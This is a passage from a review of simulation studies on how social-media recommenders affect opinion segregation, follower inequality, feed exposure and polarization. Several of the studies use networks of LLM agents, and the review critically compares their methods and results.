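| Study | Starting network | Comparison | Can a tie form between agents who disagree? | What the recommender changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cinus and colleagues | Communities with varying homophily | No recommender | Yes | Similarity between neighbours, depending on the start |
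| Dantas Franco and colleagues | Opinions unrelated to ties | Random suggestions | Yes | Whether camps form, and how many pieces the network has |
| Veider and colleagues | Opinions unrelated to ties | Search of the whole network | No, in the main runs | Number and size of the pieces |
| Zhao and colleagues | Opinions unrelated to ties | Content-based against link-based | Not if they differ by 0.45 or more | Order of segregation and polarization |

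In the last two models, agents form ties only with accounts they agree with, so the network ends up almost completely segregated by opinion under every recommender. Measured homophily is also complete if everyone reaches the same opinion, since all neighbours then agree. These models can be used to study how the network reaches its final state and how many pieces it splits into, but not whether a recommender makes the final network more segregated. Cinus and colleagues' model is better suited to that question because its agents can follow people they disagree with. In that model, most recommenders had a modest effect that depended on the starting conditions.

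Segregation is also harder to explain when agents' opinions change. If two connected agents who disagreed come to agree, their tie becomes like-minded, so measured segregation can rise even though nobody has followed or unfollowed anyone. This cannot happen with fixed groups such as ethnicity or gender, so results about closing triangles between fixed groups may not apply to opinion camps.

Opinion camps can persist when agents are able to change their ties. In *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, LLM agents organised their own network. When the researchers replaced it with a random or fixed network, one camp's opinions came to dominate.

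### Recommending people who disagree

Cinus and colleagues tested three ways to counteract PageRank. The program randomly replaced some suggestions with random accounts, popular accounts, or accounts with different opinions. In the third version, an account's chance of being chosen was proportional to the difference in opinion. This version worked best, and replacing even a small share of suggestions this way reversed PageRank's effect on both measures. Random accounts worked slightly better than popular ones.

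Part of this success is automatic, because a tie to someone with a different opinion directly lowers the correlation between neighbours, whether or not either influences the other. In one of the two opinion models, agents ignore anyone whose opinion differs from theirs by 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, so many of the new ties would not change an agent's opinion.

The remedy also depends on users accepting the suggestions. Cinus and colleagues acknowledge that people may be unlikely to follow someone who disagrees with them, and they treat their test as idealised. If a platform devoted 20% of its suggestions to people from the other side, and users accepted 10% of these but 50% of the rest, only about 5% of new ties would cross between the sides. The platform would also have to estimate its users' opinions, which are known in the simulation.

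A recommender can avoid that by suggesting accounts with few shared friends. Santos, Lelkes and Levin found that such ties moderated opinions in a population where some agents shifted their opinions towards those of the other group and others shifted theirs away. These suggestions require no political profiling, but users may find them less relevant.

Connecting agents with opposite opinions doesn't necessarily keep a network together. In simulations by Veider and colleagues, agents who moved a tie chose someone with the opposite opinion 10% of the time. Under the friend-of-a-friend rule, which limits new contacts to agents two steps away, this mostly produced isolated agents. The runs also took longer to settle, which probably gave agents more opportunities to lose their last tie, and the rule could not reconnect agents who were already disconnected.

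Zhao and colleagues suggest changing the recommender as a debate develops, for example by showing varied but acceptable opinions early on and switching to link-based recommendation when the network starts to become rigid. They did not test such a switch, because each of their simulations used the same recommender throughout. They are pessimistic about dissolving established camps, since agents in their model become less able to leave a camp as a run goes on.

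## Effects on who gains followers and visibility

When a recommender shows an account to users, some of them may follow it or react to its posts. If the recommender uses those follows or reactions to decide what to show next, the account appears more often and gains still more follows or reactions. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage, or "the rich get richer".

How much inequality a recommender creates depends on how strongly it favours accounts that already have more followers. Suppose one account has 60 followers, another has 40, and recommendations bring them 100 new followers in total. If the recommender suggests each account in proportion to its followers, they end up with about 120 and 80. The gap doubles, but the Gini coefficient stays at 0.1. If it suggests only the larger account, they end up with 160 and 40, and the coefficient rises to 0.3.

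### Repeated account recommendations

In *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems*, Fabbri and colleagues simulated 20 rounds of recommendations among 500,000 users. They took the starting network from Tuenti, a social network once popular in Spain. A tie meant that one user had posted on another's wall. In each round, a random fifth of the users received three suggestions, all friends of friends, and accepted one on average. Nobody dropped a tie or formed one without a recommendation, so a run added about 2 million ties to the original 2.8 million.

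The Gini coefficient of follower counts rose under all four recommenders tested, and fastest with SALSA and collaborative filtering. In a network with a 10% minority whose members preferred each other, the top 1% of minority accounts received over 75% of their group's exposure after only five rounds. Adamic-Adar spread suggestions more widely, but a fifth of the users still received about 75% of them.

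Even recommending random friends of friends increased inequality, though far more slowly. An account with many followers is a friend of a friend to many users, so it enters many candidate pools before any formula ranks the candidates.

It made little difference whether users always accepted the first suggestion, picked one at random or favored those near the top. None of these rules depended on similarity, so the result is consistent with the large effect that a preference for similar accounts has on segregation.

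*Link recommendations* (Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues, 2022) simulated 1,000 accounts that followed about 30 others on average. In each of 30 rounds, every account followed the top suggestion and dropped a random tie, so the number of ties stayed constant. Clustering rose under all five algorithms tested, and follower inequality rose under four: personalised PageRank, Twitter's method based on SALSA, a count of two-step paths, and a count of accounts that both users follow.

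The exception was Node2Vec, which reduced follower inequality. It uses random walks through the network to give each account a list of numbers, with similar lists for accounts in similar surroundings. It then suggests the account with the most similar list, whether or not that account is popular. Cumulative advantage is common among these recommenders but avoidable. However, Ferrara and colleagues assumed that all five algorithms make equally relevant suggestions, so the experiment does not show whether users would accept Node2Vec's suggestions as readily as the others.

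### Which group loses visibility

An account's chances of gaining followers also depend on its group, because groups compete for them. *Visibility of minorities in social networks* (Karimi, Génois and colleagues, 2017) models this competition without a recommender. In the model, new accounts join one at a time and prefer accounts with many ties. A homophily setting *h*, from 0 to 1, weights accounts in the newcomer's own group by *h* and all others by 1 − *h*. At *h* = 0.8, a newcomer is four times as likely to choose an account from its own group as an equally popular one from the other group.

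When every tie crosses between the groups, a minority of 20% holds more than 40% of the ties, since the majority has only a few minority accounts to choose from. The minority's disadvantage is greatest at a homophily of about 0.8. At that level, majority newcomers mostly choose their own group, while many minority newcomers still choose majority accounts because those are more popular. At a homophily of 1, accounts connect only within their own group, so each group's share of ties equals its share of accounts.

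Fabbri and colleagues seem to contradict this, because in their simulation a minority that preferred the majority received less exposure than its size would suggest. The results differ because each group prefers the other in Karimi and colleagues' model, while the majority in Fabbri and colleagues' network had no preference and so didn't follow the minority enough to offset the minority's follows to the majority.

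The majority's preferences usually affect rankings more than the minority's because the majority makes most of the follows. In *Inequality and Inequity in Network-based Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*, Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues (2021) applied PageRank and Twitter's method once to simulated networks. The top ranks contained too few minority accounts when the majority preferred its own group, and too many when the majority preferred the minority. Including lower ranks hardly helped, and in some networks a minority that was underrepresented in the top 5% was still underrepresented in the top 80%.

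Repeated recommendations can strengthen or reverse the initial pattern. Friend-of-a-friend suggestions follow two ties in a row, so the share of two-step paths that end at a minority account gives a simple estimate of their effect. The table compares this share with the minority's share of existing follows, using both studies' settings and assuming that members of both groups follow the same number of accounts. For Ferrara and colleagues, it uses the shares that their network-building rule converges to. The last column shows the change in the minority's exposure or, for Ferrara and colleagues, the change in its share of the top tenth of accounts by PageRank.

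| Study and preferences | Minority's size | Share of follows received | Share of two-step paths | Result for the minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabbri: minority prefers itself, majority neutral | 10% | 14% | 16% | Gain |
| Fabbri: minority prefers itself, majority neutral | 45% | 68% | 79% | Gain |
| Fabbri: both prefer themselves | 30% | 34% | 37% | Gain |
| Fabbri: minority prefers the majority, majority neutral | 30% | 23% | 24% | Slight loss |
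| Ferrara: homophily 0.8 in both groups | 30% | 17% | 11% | Loss |
| Ferrara: homophily 0.9 in the minority, 0.7 in the majority | 30% | 44% | 52% | Gain |
| Ferrara: homophily 0.2 in both groups | 30% | 83% | 62% | Loss |

For the recommenders that follow paths through the network, the estimate gets the direction of the change right in six of the seven cases. In the seventh, it predicts a tiny gain, but the simulation produced a slight loss.

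In the last row, the minority starts out very popular. Majority users give 95% of their follows to minority accounts, but those accounts give 44% of theirs to the majority. Following two links from a majority user therefore leads to another majority account 43% of the time, compared with 5% for one link. The recommender suggests many more majority accounts than these users would choose on their own, so the minority loses part of its advantage. Ferrara and colleagues were surprised to find that ties within the minority also become more common, so a group can become more tightly connected while losing visibility.

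When both groups prefer their own members, changing homophily from 0.8 in both groups to 0.9 in the minority and 0.7 in the majority turns a loss into a gain. In Fabbri and colleagues' simulations, the minority's homophily mainly affected how fast the gap in exposure grew, and the minority's size affected how large the gap became. Knowing only that users prefer their own group is therefore not enough to predict which group a recommender will favour.

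The effect on the minority's visibility also depends on the algorithm. Recommendations based on how many accounts two users both follow often drastically raised or lowered it, while Node2Vec had smaller effects that were positive about as often as negative.

### What six feeds show

A feed can concentrate attention even if nobody gains or loses a follower. Morini and colleagues tested this with the six recommenders and 12-place feeds described earlier, on a fixed network of 1,000 agents over 720 hourly rounds (30 days). An active agent published a post with probability 0.3, commented with probability 0.5 or reacted with probability 0.2. To comment or react, it picked a post from its feed at random. All agents behaved alike, so they could differ only in their position in the network and the posts they saw.

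The table gives averages over ten runs. "Posts" includes comments, which made up about five in eight of the items.

| Recommender | Posts shown to anyone | Authors shown to anyone | Gini, posts | Gini, authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-chronological | 38.5% | 99.6% | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Popularity | 1.8% | 29.2% | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Collaborative filtering | 99.4% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Follower, reverse-chronological | 93.1% | 100% | 0.57 | 0.37 |
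| Follower, popularity | 74.3% | almost 100% | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Linear ranker | 97.6% | 100% | 0.46 | 0.43 |

When ranking posts from across the platform by popularity, the recommender left more than two thirds of authors out of every feed. Collaborative filtering showed every author in at least one feed, because each agent's feed depended on a different set of similar agents. Reserving places for followed accounts also led feeds to show many more different posts overall, even when popularity determined the order.

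The chronological feed never showed over 60% of posts, but almost every author appeared at some point, because frequent posters get many chances to be shown. Ranking posts from followed accounts by popularity also showed nearly every author, but exposure was almost as unequal as with platform-wide popularity ranking. Measuring only the share of authors shown would make that feed look fair to authors despite this inequality.

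### The same signal in two candidate pools

The two popularity feeds also favoured different authors. Morini and colleagues ranked authors by their number of neighbours and measured each one's reach, the share of users who saw at least one of their posts. When the feed reserved places for followed accounts, adding popularity ranking raised the reach of the best-connected 5% of authors by up to about 40 percentage points, while authors with few or a moderate number of neighbours generally lost reach. Compared with a chronological feed, platform-wide popularity ranking gave well-connected authors no such advantage.

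In the platform-wide feed, a post's chance of appearing does not depend on who follows its author. When the feed reserves places for followed accounts, a new post competes for a place in the feed of each of its author's neighbours. Authors in this network had between 10 and 182 neighbours.

Suppose each neighbour has a 1% chance of giving a new post its first point. The post then has a 10% chance of getting at least one point if its author has 10 neighbours, and an 84% chance if its author has 182. Once it has a point, it ranks above posts with none in every neighbour's feed, and it can start competing for the places open to the whole platform. Popularity ranking therefore makes posts by authors with more neighbours more likely to gain an early lead, which further reactions can extend.

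To check this explanation, Morini and colleagues replaced the network with one where ties were random and no agent had very many ties. The share of recommendations for the best-connected 5% of authors was then only about a fifth as large. Adding triangles to the original network, which increases clustering, hardly changed anything. Unequal numbers of ties therefore matter much more than clustering for this outcome.

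The linear ranker also favoured well-connected authors, but only weakly, and it gave them no more reach than the chronological feed of followed accounts did.

### Early luck

Popularity ranking also made a post's early reactions a strong predictor of its later exposure. Morini and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the points posts had at a given age and their later appearances in feeds. This correlation is 1 if both measures put the posts in the same order. It reached 0.98 two hours after publication with platform-wide popularity ranking and peaked at about 0.77 with popularity ranking among followed accounts. It stayed below 0.03 for collaborative filtering, below 0.15 for the chronological feed with followed accounts and below 0.24 for the linear ranker.

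The agents reacted at random, so posts with more early points were not better or more appealing. But a post can earn points only while it ranks high enough to be seen, so one that doesn't earn enough early cannot catch up. On a platform that works this way, early success can predict later success even when it is unrelated to quality.

The correlation of 0.98 mainly reflects the division between posts that appeared in feeds and posts that didn't. About 98% of posts never appeared in any feed, so they had no early points and no later exposure. That alone brings the correlation close to 1, provided that the few posts with early points continue to appear, even if the number of points makes no difference among those few. The correlation of 0.77 is more informative about the effect of extra points, because about three quarters of posts in that case appeared in at least one feed.

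### Larger networks, longer feeds and longer runs

As the simulated platform grew, the feed that ranked posts from followed accounts by popularity showed a much smaller share of posts. The share fell far less for the chronological feed of followed accounts, which still showed 89% of posts when there were 10,000 agents. Morini and colleagues kept network density constant, so agents in larger networks also had more neighbours.

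| Agents | Neighbours per agent | Posts shown, chronological | Posts shown, popularity | Posts shown, follower popularity | Authors shown, follower popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 38.5% | 1.8% | 74.3% | almost 100% |
| 5,000 | 99 | 7.8% | 0.3% | 36.8% | 98.6% |
| 10,000 | 198 | 3.9% | 0.2% | 21.0% | 88.4% |

With 198 neighbours, there are ten times as many candidate posts for the places reserved for followed accounts, and the same popular posts appear in more of the feeds. In the largest network, early points predicted later exposure almost as well as they did with platform-wide popularity. Collaborative filtering and the linear ranker still showed nearly all posts.

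These figures do not separate the effect of the number of users from the effect of how many accounts each one follows. Real users do not follow ten times as many people when their platform grows tenfold, so extending the table to millions of users would be misleading. The table does suggest that the results for 20 neighbours may not hold for people who follow hundreds of accounts.

Longer feeds spread exposure more widely. Doubling the feed from 12 places to 24 raised the share of posts shown from 38.5% to 76% with chronological ranking, and from 74% to 95% with popularity ranking among followed accounts. Platform-wide popularity ranking still showed under 5% of posts. A longer feed did not reduce the relative advantage of well-connected authors.

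By contrast, when posts stayed eligible for 48 hours instead of 24, the share of authors who appeared in the platform-wide popularity feed fell from 39% to 25%, because successful posts kept their places.

The length of the simulation affected which popularity feed looked more unequal. Over 90 days instead of 30, the share of authors who appeared in the platform-wide popularity feed rose from 29% to 67%, and the Gini coefficient for authors fell from 0.85 to 0.64. When popularity ranking was limited to followed accounts, the coefficient fell only from 0.73 to 0.71, so this feed became the more unequal of the two. Chance affects each new post separately in the platform-wide feed, so different authors become visible over time, whereas the unchanging network lets the same authors keep their early advantage in the followed-accounts feed. A short simulation can therefore overstate the long-run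 inequality among authors under platform-wide popularity ranking.

### What the fixed network and random reactions leave out

In this experiment, a visible post can gain reactions, but its author can't gain followers. On a real platform, some readers would follow people whose posts were popular, and those people's later posts would then compete in more feeds. That would probably strengthen the advantage of well-connected authors. The network has no communities or homophily, so the experiment can't show which groups lose visibility. Agents also can't find posts through shares or search.

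Random reactions remove any difference in quality between creators. *Individual Fairness for Social Media Influencers* (Ionescu, Pagan and Hannák, 2023) instead assumes that users agree on the quality of every creator and follow a recommended creator only if that creator is better than all those they already follow.

Even so, luck can decide who leads. Suppose there are ten creators and many users, and everyone's first recommendation is random. Each creator gets about 10% of the users, and one is slightly ahead by chance. The recommender then suggests only the most-followed creator. If that is the fifth best, it ends up with 60% of the users, because everyone who started with someone worse follows it too. The other creators keep about 10% each, and nothing changes after that. The best creator ends up with the most followers only one time in ten.

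Quality helps creators gain followers only if the recommender keeps giving less popular creators a chance. If every creator has some chance of being recommended, all users eventually follow the best one, whether the chances are equal or rise with the number of followers. However, this can take a long time, and Ionescu and colleagues could guarantee a fair final rank only for the best and worst creators.

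*A Coupled Friedkin-Johnsen Model of Popularity Dynamics in Social Media* (2025) combines quality with social influence and popularity-based recommendation. When the model leaves out quality, creators who get early attention from prominent users stay successful. When it includes all three factors, quality matters most. Morini and colleagues' experiment thus shows how much inequality ranking can create when quality plays no role. Luck alone would probably account for less inequality among real users.

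Differences in taste can also change who gains visibility. *The Few-get-richer* (Germano, Gómez and Le Mens, 2019) studies popularity rankings of items from distinct classes, such as left-leaning and right-leaning news sites. If people prefer different classes but tend to click on whatever ranks high, a class can attract more total traffic when it contains fewer items. Its supporters concentrate their clicks on those few items, which rise in the ranking and then attract other readers. The paper derives this effect mathematically and tests it in an online experiment with human participants. Simulated agents that react at random would never produce it, because they have no preferences.

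### Misjudging how common a trait is

Unequal visibility can also mislead users about how common an opinion is. Suppose 5 of 100 users hold some opinion, and each of them has ten times as many followers as each of the other 95. About 34% of all follows then lead to someone with that opinion, so it looks far more common than it is. Researchers call an extreme case of this the "majority illusion".

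Homophily also distorts people's impressions of group size. *Minorities in networks and algorithms* (Karimi, Oliveira and Strohmaier, 2022) describes surveys in several countries that asked people how common certain attributes were among their friends and in the general population. The surveys and a network model indicated that the minority and the majority both overestimate their own size when homophily is high, while people tend to overestimate the minority's size when homophily is low.

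In *Bias Reduction in Social Networks through Agent-Based Simulations*, Bartley, Burghardt and Lerman (2024) tested whether a feed could reduce errors in how common a trait appears to users. They based a network of 173,000 users on 2014 Twitter data and randomly gave 5%, 15% or 50% of the users a trait. Over 36 simulated hours, 5,599 of the users read posts by accounts they followed and by accounts that those accounts followed. These users liked a post with probability 0.20 if its author matched them on the trait and 0.05 otherwise. The researchers measured bias as the trait's frequency in what users saw minus its true frequency.

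Researchers compared random and chronological feeds, two neural networks trained on likes, and an algorithm of their own. Their algorithm compares the average follower count of accounts with a given trait to the average for all accounts, and chooses the posts that bring the two closest together. Its bias was about as low as the random feed's, and users liked a similar share of the posts they saw as with the other feeds. Over time, however, exposure became less evenly spread among accounts than with the random feed. It was about as unequal as with the chronological feed, and sometimes as unequal as with the neural networks.

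The neural networks showed users too few posts by people with the trait, probably because of the rule for likes. If 5% of users have the trait, readers like posts by those users about 6% of the time and other posts about 19% of the time. A recommender that learns from likes will therefore favour authors without the trait, even though their posts are no better.

The comparison with a random feed is an easier test than it seems, because Bartley and colleagues assigned the trait at random. Accounts with the trait had no more followers than others on average, so a random selection of posts was already nearly unbiased. If popular accounts shared the trait, random posts from a user's surroundings would reproduce the majority illusion. A correction would be most useful in that case, but a real platform would first have to know which users have the trait.

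## Experiments that remove, delay or change the recommender

When researchers switch off a simulated recommender, they have to fill the feed another way, which may be with posts by followed accounts, the newest posts on the whole platform or a random selection. The measured effect is the difference between results with the recommender and results with its replacement, so two experiments that both "remove the algorithm" can measure different effects. Some of these experiments mainly test the simulator, as when Yang and colleagues ran OASIS without its recommender. Most are designed to measure how the recommender affects ties, exposure or opinions.

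### A platform "without algorithms"

Press coverage presented the experiment by Larooij and Törnberg as proof that social media has problems even without algorithms. Richter (2025) reported in the *Science* news item *Don't blame the algorithms for online polarization* that echo chambers and extreme voices always emerged among the simulated users. Törnberg says in the article *Study: Social media probably can't be fixed* that "we didn't need to put any algorithms in".

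The simulated platform did have a recommender, though. It filled five of the ten places in each feed by popularity ranking, choosing from all accounts the user did not follow.

Those five places matter for the follow graph because an agent can only follow accounts it has come across, either through recommended posts or through reposts by accounts it already follows. The published averages suggest that agents kept meeting new accounts. On average, a run had about 5,250 reposts and ended with about 3,450 ties. Agents followed 73.6% of the accounts they considered, so they must have considered about 4,700. If an agent considers an author once per repost and never unfollows anyone, about nine in ten reposts were of authors the agent did not yet follow.

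Larooij and Törnberg accurately write that the platform lacks "complex recommendation algorithms", but elsewhere they wrongly write that it has no recommendation algorithms at all. The base ranking ignores political party and does not adapt to the reader's tastes, so the E-I index of −0.84 shows that these agents sort themselves by party even when the recommender doesn't sort them. The experiment doesn't show what a personalised recommender would add, because none of the tested versions favours like-minded accounts. With the index already at −0.84, segregation would also have little room to increase.

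### Six changes to the platform

Larooij and Törnberg tested six changes that other researchers had proposed as improvements. Four affect only the five places for posts by unfollowed accounts. The other two hide information from the agents. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Version | Change | Follow rate | Followers per account | Followers of the top account | Reposts of the top post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
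| Base | None | 73.6% | 6.9 | 203 | 243 |
| Chronological | Newest posts instead of popular ones | 69.5% | 6.9 | 56 | 57 |
| Downplay dominant | Favours posts with few reposts | 74.2% | 7.4 | 132 | 121 |
| Boost out-partisan | Favours posts by political opponents | 77.1% | 6.9 | 188 | 181 |
| Bridging attributes | Favours posts that show empathy and reasoning | 64.3% | 5.9 | 168 | 180 |
| Hide statistics | No repost or follower counts | 81.5% | 8.4 | 190 | 169 |
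| Hide biographies | No biography when deciding whom to follow | 68.5% | 6.1 | 192 | 200 |

The chronological version had by far the largest effect on inequality. The Gini coefficient fell from 0.83 to 0.51 for followers and from 0.94 to 0.73 for reposts. Agents followed as many accounts as before but spread their follows more widely. Random following would have given a coefficient of about 0.2 for followers. Replacing popularity with recency in half of the feed therefore removed about half of the follower inequality above the random level, so the ranking rule causes much of the inequality in this model, whatever its role in segregation.

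The chronological feed did not reduce segregation. The correlation between agents' partisanship and their follower counts, 0.11 on the base platform, became stronger. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when the other posts in the feed are less striking, but they did not test this. They also warn that chronological feeds tend to reduce engagement, as trials on real users have found.

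Favouring posts with few reposts also reduced inequality, though by less, and had no measurable effect on segregation.

Boosting posts by political opponents changed very little, probably because agents choose a post to repost before they decide whether to follow its author. If an agent reposts only what it agrees with, it will seldom consider following an opponent, however many appear in its feed. That would also explain why the follow rate did not fall.

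The same order of decisions may explain why hiding biographies hardly affected segregation. By the time an agent would see the biography, it has already read and reposted one of the author's posts. Hiding statistics made agents follow more accounts. Agents often cited follower counts when explaining their decisions, so without these numbers they had one fewer reason to reject an account.

Larooij and Törnberg treat their results as upper bounds, because they made each change more extreme than a real platform plausibly would. However, the four ranking changes affected only half of the feed, and a platform could change all of it. Less partisan agents might also respond more strongly to the same feed. The main runs used GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024. Two other models gave similar results for the base platform, but Larooij and Törnberg do not report testing the six changes with them.

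### Two kinds of bridging ranking

Bridging ranking favours posts that people are likely to value across group lines. Larooij and Törnberg approximated it with an automatic tool that scores texts for qualities such as empathy and reasoning. This ranking reduced segregation the most, moving the E-I index from −0.84 to −0.74, which means the share of ties between political groups rose from 8% to 13%.

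Some of this difference may be due to chance. The five base runs ended between −0.89 and −0.74, so one run without any change was as mixed as the average bridging run. That run also had almost no correlation between partisanship and follower counts (0.01), and weakening this correlation was the other main benefit of bridging. If the bridging runs varied as much as the base runs, the difference in the index would be about 2.7 standard errors. That would be fairly good evidence if Larooij and Törnberg had tested only bridging, but it is weaker because bridging was the best result out of six.

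Agents also followed fewer accounts under bridging. The averages imply that ties between groups rose from roughly 280 to 380, while ties within groups fell by about 600. If only the ties between groups had changed, the index would have reached about −0.78.

Bridging scores appear to replace popularity in the ranking, so this version differs from the base platform in two ways. The chronological feed is a better comparison for inequality because it doesn't use popularity either. The Gini coefficient for followers was 0.51 with the chronological feed, 0.83 on the base platform and slightly higher with bridging. Bridging thus created about as much inequality as popularity did. A score that is the same for all readers can direct everyone to the same few posts, even if it measures something desirable.

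*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* tests changes to the feed separately. Its agents receive 40 posts in each of 20 steps. Four experimental versions of the feed alter the number, position or source of news posts, and the researchers compare each version with an unmodified feed. They measure engagement with the news, but not ties.

An earlier test of bridging had much more encouraging results. *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models* (Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues, 2023) used 500 GPT-3.5 agents in a fixed network, where each followed 30 others, mostly with similar politics. The simulation covered about one day, during which 30% of the agents liked and commented on posts. The study's E-I indices are based on comments and likes instead of ties, and the table converts them into the share of comments and likes that crossed party lines.

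| Posts from | Ranked by | Comments across parties | Likes across parties | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed accounts | Likes and comments | 6% | 2% | 0.09 |
| All accounts | Likes and comments | 15% | 11% | 0.13 |
| All accounts | Likes from the party opposing the author's | 67% | 41% | 0.07 |

Each row differs from the one above it in only one respect. Opening the feed to all accounts increased contact between the parties but also made the conversation more toxic. Agents replied to posts that upset them, and their replies pushed those posts up the ranking. When the feed counted only likes from opponents, an angry reply no longer raised a post's rank, and toxicity fell below the level of the first feed.

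The increase in likes across parties partly results from the method, because the feed selects posts that opponents have already liked. This problem affects comments and toxicity less. Törnberg and colleagues do not report how much the results varied between runs, and they call their findings preliminary.

The two bridging experiments don't contradict each other. In 2023, bridging controlled the whole feed and relied on opponents' actual likes, whereas in 2025 it controlled half of the feed and relied on the wording of posts. Liking a post is also a much smaller commitment than following its author. For example, an agent can like a post about LGBTQ representation in country music, one of the topics that rose to the top of the 2023 feed, without wanting to see everything its author writes.

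### More ties or more readers

Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues tested two mechanisms, one that adds 200 ties and one that shows each post to four extra readers. They tested each with Jaccard similarity and with PageRank weighted by opinion. In the baseline, posts reach only the author's neighbours.

After 200 steps, the variance of opinion averaged 0.64 in the baseline and was higher in all four recommendation conditions. The increase was smallest for ties chosen by Jaccard similarity, at 0.05 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.10), and largest for extra readers chosen by PageRank, at 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21). The standard deviation between baseline runs was larger, at 0.15, but every condition used the same ten networks and starting opinions, so the researchers could compare each run with its own baseline. In a different type of network, with five communities, the increases ranged from 0.07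 to 0.14.

These comparisons cover equal numbers of steps, but agents with recommendations read 80% more posts, because a post reaches about nine agents with recommendations and about five in the baseline. Each post an agent reads can change its opinion, and these agents often become more extreme. In a separate test, agents who read a post from the opposite side moved further towards their own side in 27% to 40% of cases, depending on the language model. A recommender could therefore increase polarization just by making agents read more, whichever posts it selected.

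To remove this effect, Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues stopped each run with recommendations once its agents had read as many posts as in the full baseline run. This happened after 113 steps on average, close to the 111 expected if each post has nine readers instead of five. In the table, extremity is the average distance from a neutral opinion, and a reinforcing interaction is one in which a reader on the author's side becomes more extreme.

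| Condition, with equal reading | Variance | Extremity | Reinforcing interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 0.64 | 0.80 | 89 |
| Ties by Jaccard | 0.68 | 0.85 | 116 |
| Ties by PageRank | 0.69 | 0.86 | 128 |
| Readers by Jaccard | 0.68 | 0.85 | 97 |
| Readers by PageRank | 0.72 | 0.87 | 105 |

The increase in variance shrinks to between 0.04 and 0.08. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these differences, so it is unclear how much of the effect would remain in a larger experiment.

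Even a reliable difference would not show that the scoring formulas caused it. With recommendations, agents read fewer different posts, and each post had more readers, including some who would never have seen it in the baseline. Adding ties or readers at random would do the same. The experiment has no random condition, so it can't separate the effect of choosing similar agents from the effect of spreading posts more widely.

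The program had much the same effect whether it added ties or readers. That is unsurprising, because a tie in this model does little except deliver posts. Agents don't repost, and the recommender never uses the new ties to suggest further ones. On a platform with reposts and such suggestions, a new tie could have a larger effect than a few extra readers.

The prompt may also account for some of the polarization. It tells the language model that a post it agrees with can strengthen its view and a strongly opposing one can provoke resistance, but that it can also be persuaded or keep the same view. Agents without these instructions might respond differently to additional posts.

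### When disagreement pushes opinions apart

If agents move away from views they dislike, a recommender that hides those views can reduce polarization while increasing segregation. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) uses a rule-based model of this kind to compare three platforms: one that is neutral, one that favours similar opinions, and one that favours controversy.

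| Platform | Variance of opinion | Assortativity |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.98 | About 0 |
| Favours controversy | 0.89 | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| Favours similar opinions | 0.66 | 0.9 to 1.0 |

On the neutral platform, half the posts in every feed push the reader's opinion away, so nearly all agents soon reach one of the two extremes, though they remain connected to agents on both sides. The similarity platform shows few opposing posts, so opinions move apart more slowly, but almost all ties end up connecting agents who agree. Replacing the similarity recommender with a neutral one would remove the echo chambers but make opinions more extreme.

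The result depends on how agents react to disagreement. In another version of the model, where agents' opinions only move towards each other, a recommender that favours similar opinions preserves moderate differences that contact might otherwise reduce, and agents see hardly any of the disagreement that remains.

In Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues' simulation, agents also react against opposing posts, but recommendations based partly on similar opinions made them more polarized. Much of the contrast is probably due to the baselines, since the neutral platform keeps showing agents opposing posts, while the network without recommendations shows them fewer posts of every kind.

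### Starting the recommender early or late

Koley and Digrajkar tested whether it matters when a platform introduces its recommender. Their main simulations had 100 agents and ran for 50 steps, with the recommender starting at step 10, 25 or 40.

The paper contradicts itself about its main result. According to the abstract and conclusion, transitivity is 10% lower when the recommender starts at step 10 than when it starts at step 40. According to the discussion and a test with a simpler recommender, a late start lowers transitivity. The contradiction can't be resolved from the results tables, because none of them lists transitivity by starting time. The only figures for specific starting times are in the discussion, which gives 0.27 for step 10 and 0.24 for step 40.

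The version in the discussion is more plausible because, in the same simulations, networks with a recommender were more clustered than networks without one. A network that spent 40 of its 50 steps without recommendations should therefore be less clustered than one that spent 10 steps without them.

A late start also made the content agents saw about 9% more varied, but posts did not spread as far. The paper's measure of spread was 14.1 with the late start, compared with 16.3 with the early one.

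Koley and Digrajkar attribute the difference to the order in which ties form. If recommendations start early, agents mostly meet and follow similar accounts. If recommendations start late, agents have already formed ties between clusters, and these ties persist.

However, a later start also means fewer recommendations. By step 50, a recommender that started at step 10 has run for 40 steps, while one that started at step 40 has run for 10. Koley and Digrajkar estimate that 58% of the effect comes from ties formed before the recommender started, 27% from more varied content at that point, and 15% from the smaller number of recommendations. But a later start always came with a shorter period of recommendations in the simulations, so the two can't be separated without further assumptions. The gap between runs with and without a recommender was also about twice as large late in the run as early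 on, as one would expect if the effect builds up with every step of recommendations.

Longer runs could help resolve this. When Koley and Digrajkar ran the model for 200 steps, density and clustering settled after about step 80. If early and late starts still led to different networks at step 200, the timing itself would matter; otherwise, starting late would only postpone the clustering. The authors acknowledge that slower changes could reverse the early pattern.

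The effect also shrank as the network grew, from 10% with 100 agents to 8% with 1,000 and 6% with 5,000. It was 5% with 10,000 agents, but that result came from only three runs and was not statistically significant. In preliminary tests with 100 agents whose posting rates varied more realistically, the effect fell to 7%. The mix of users mattered at least as much as the timing. Raising the share of very active users from 20% to 80% lowered transitivity by 14%.

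Koley and Digrajkar cautiously suggest that a new platform could start with a chronological feed and add recommendations after about 25 steps, or three to four weeks if a step represents a day. This advice would be useful only if the delay has a lasting effect.

Unlike Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues, they also tested a random recommender. It increased network density, clustering and the share of users who stayed, but by less than the recommenders that select posts for each user. Part of a recommender's effect on a network therefore comes from introducing agents to more accounts, however it chooses them.

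### Two rankings on four kinds of platform

The same change of ranking can have very different effects on different platforms. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues, 2026) compared a newest-first feed with one that puts the most reshared messages first, on simplified versions of Reddit, Facebook, Twitter and TikTok. The simulations used about 10,000 agents, 10,000 steps and ten runs for each combination of feed and platform.

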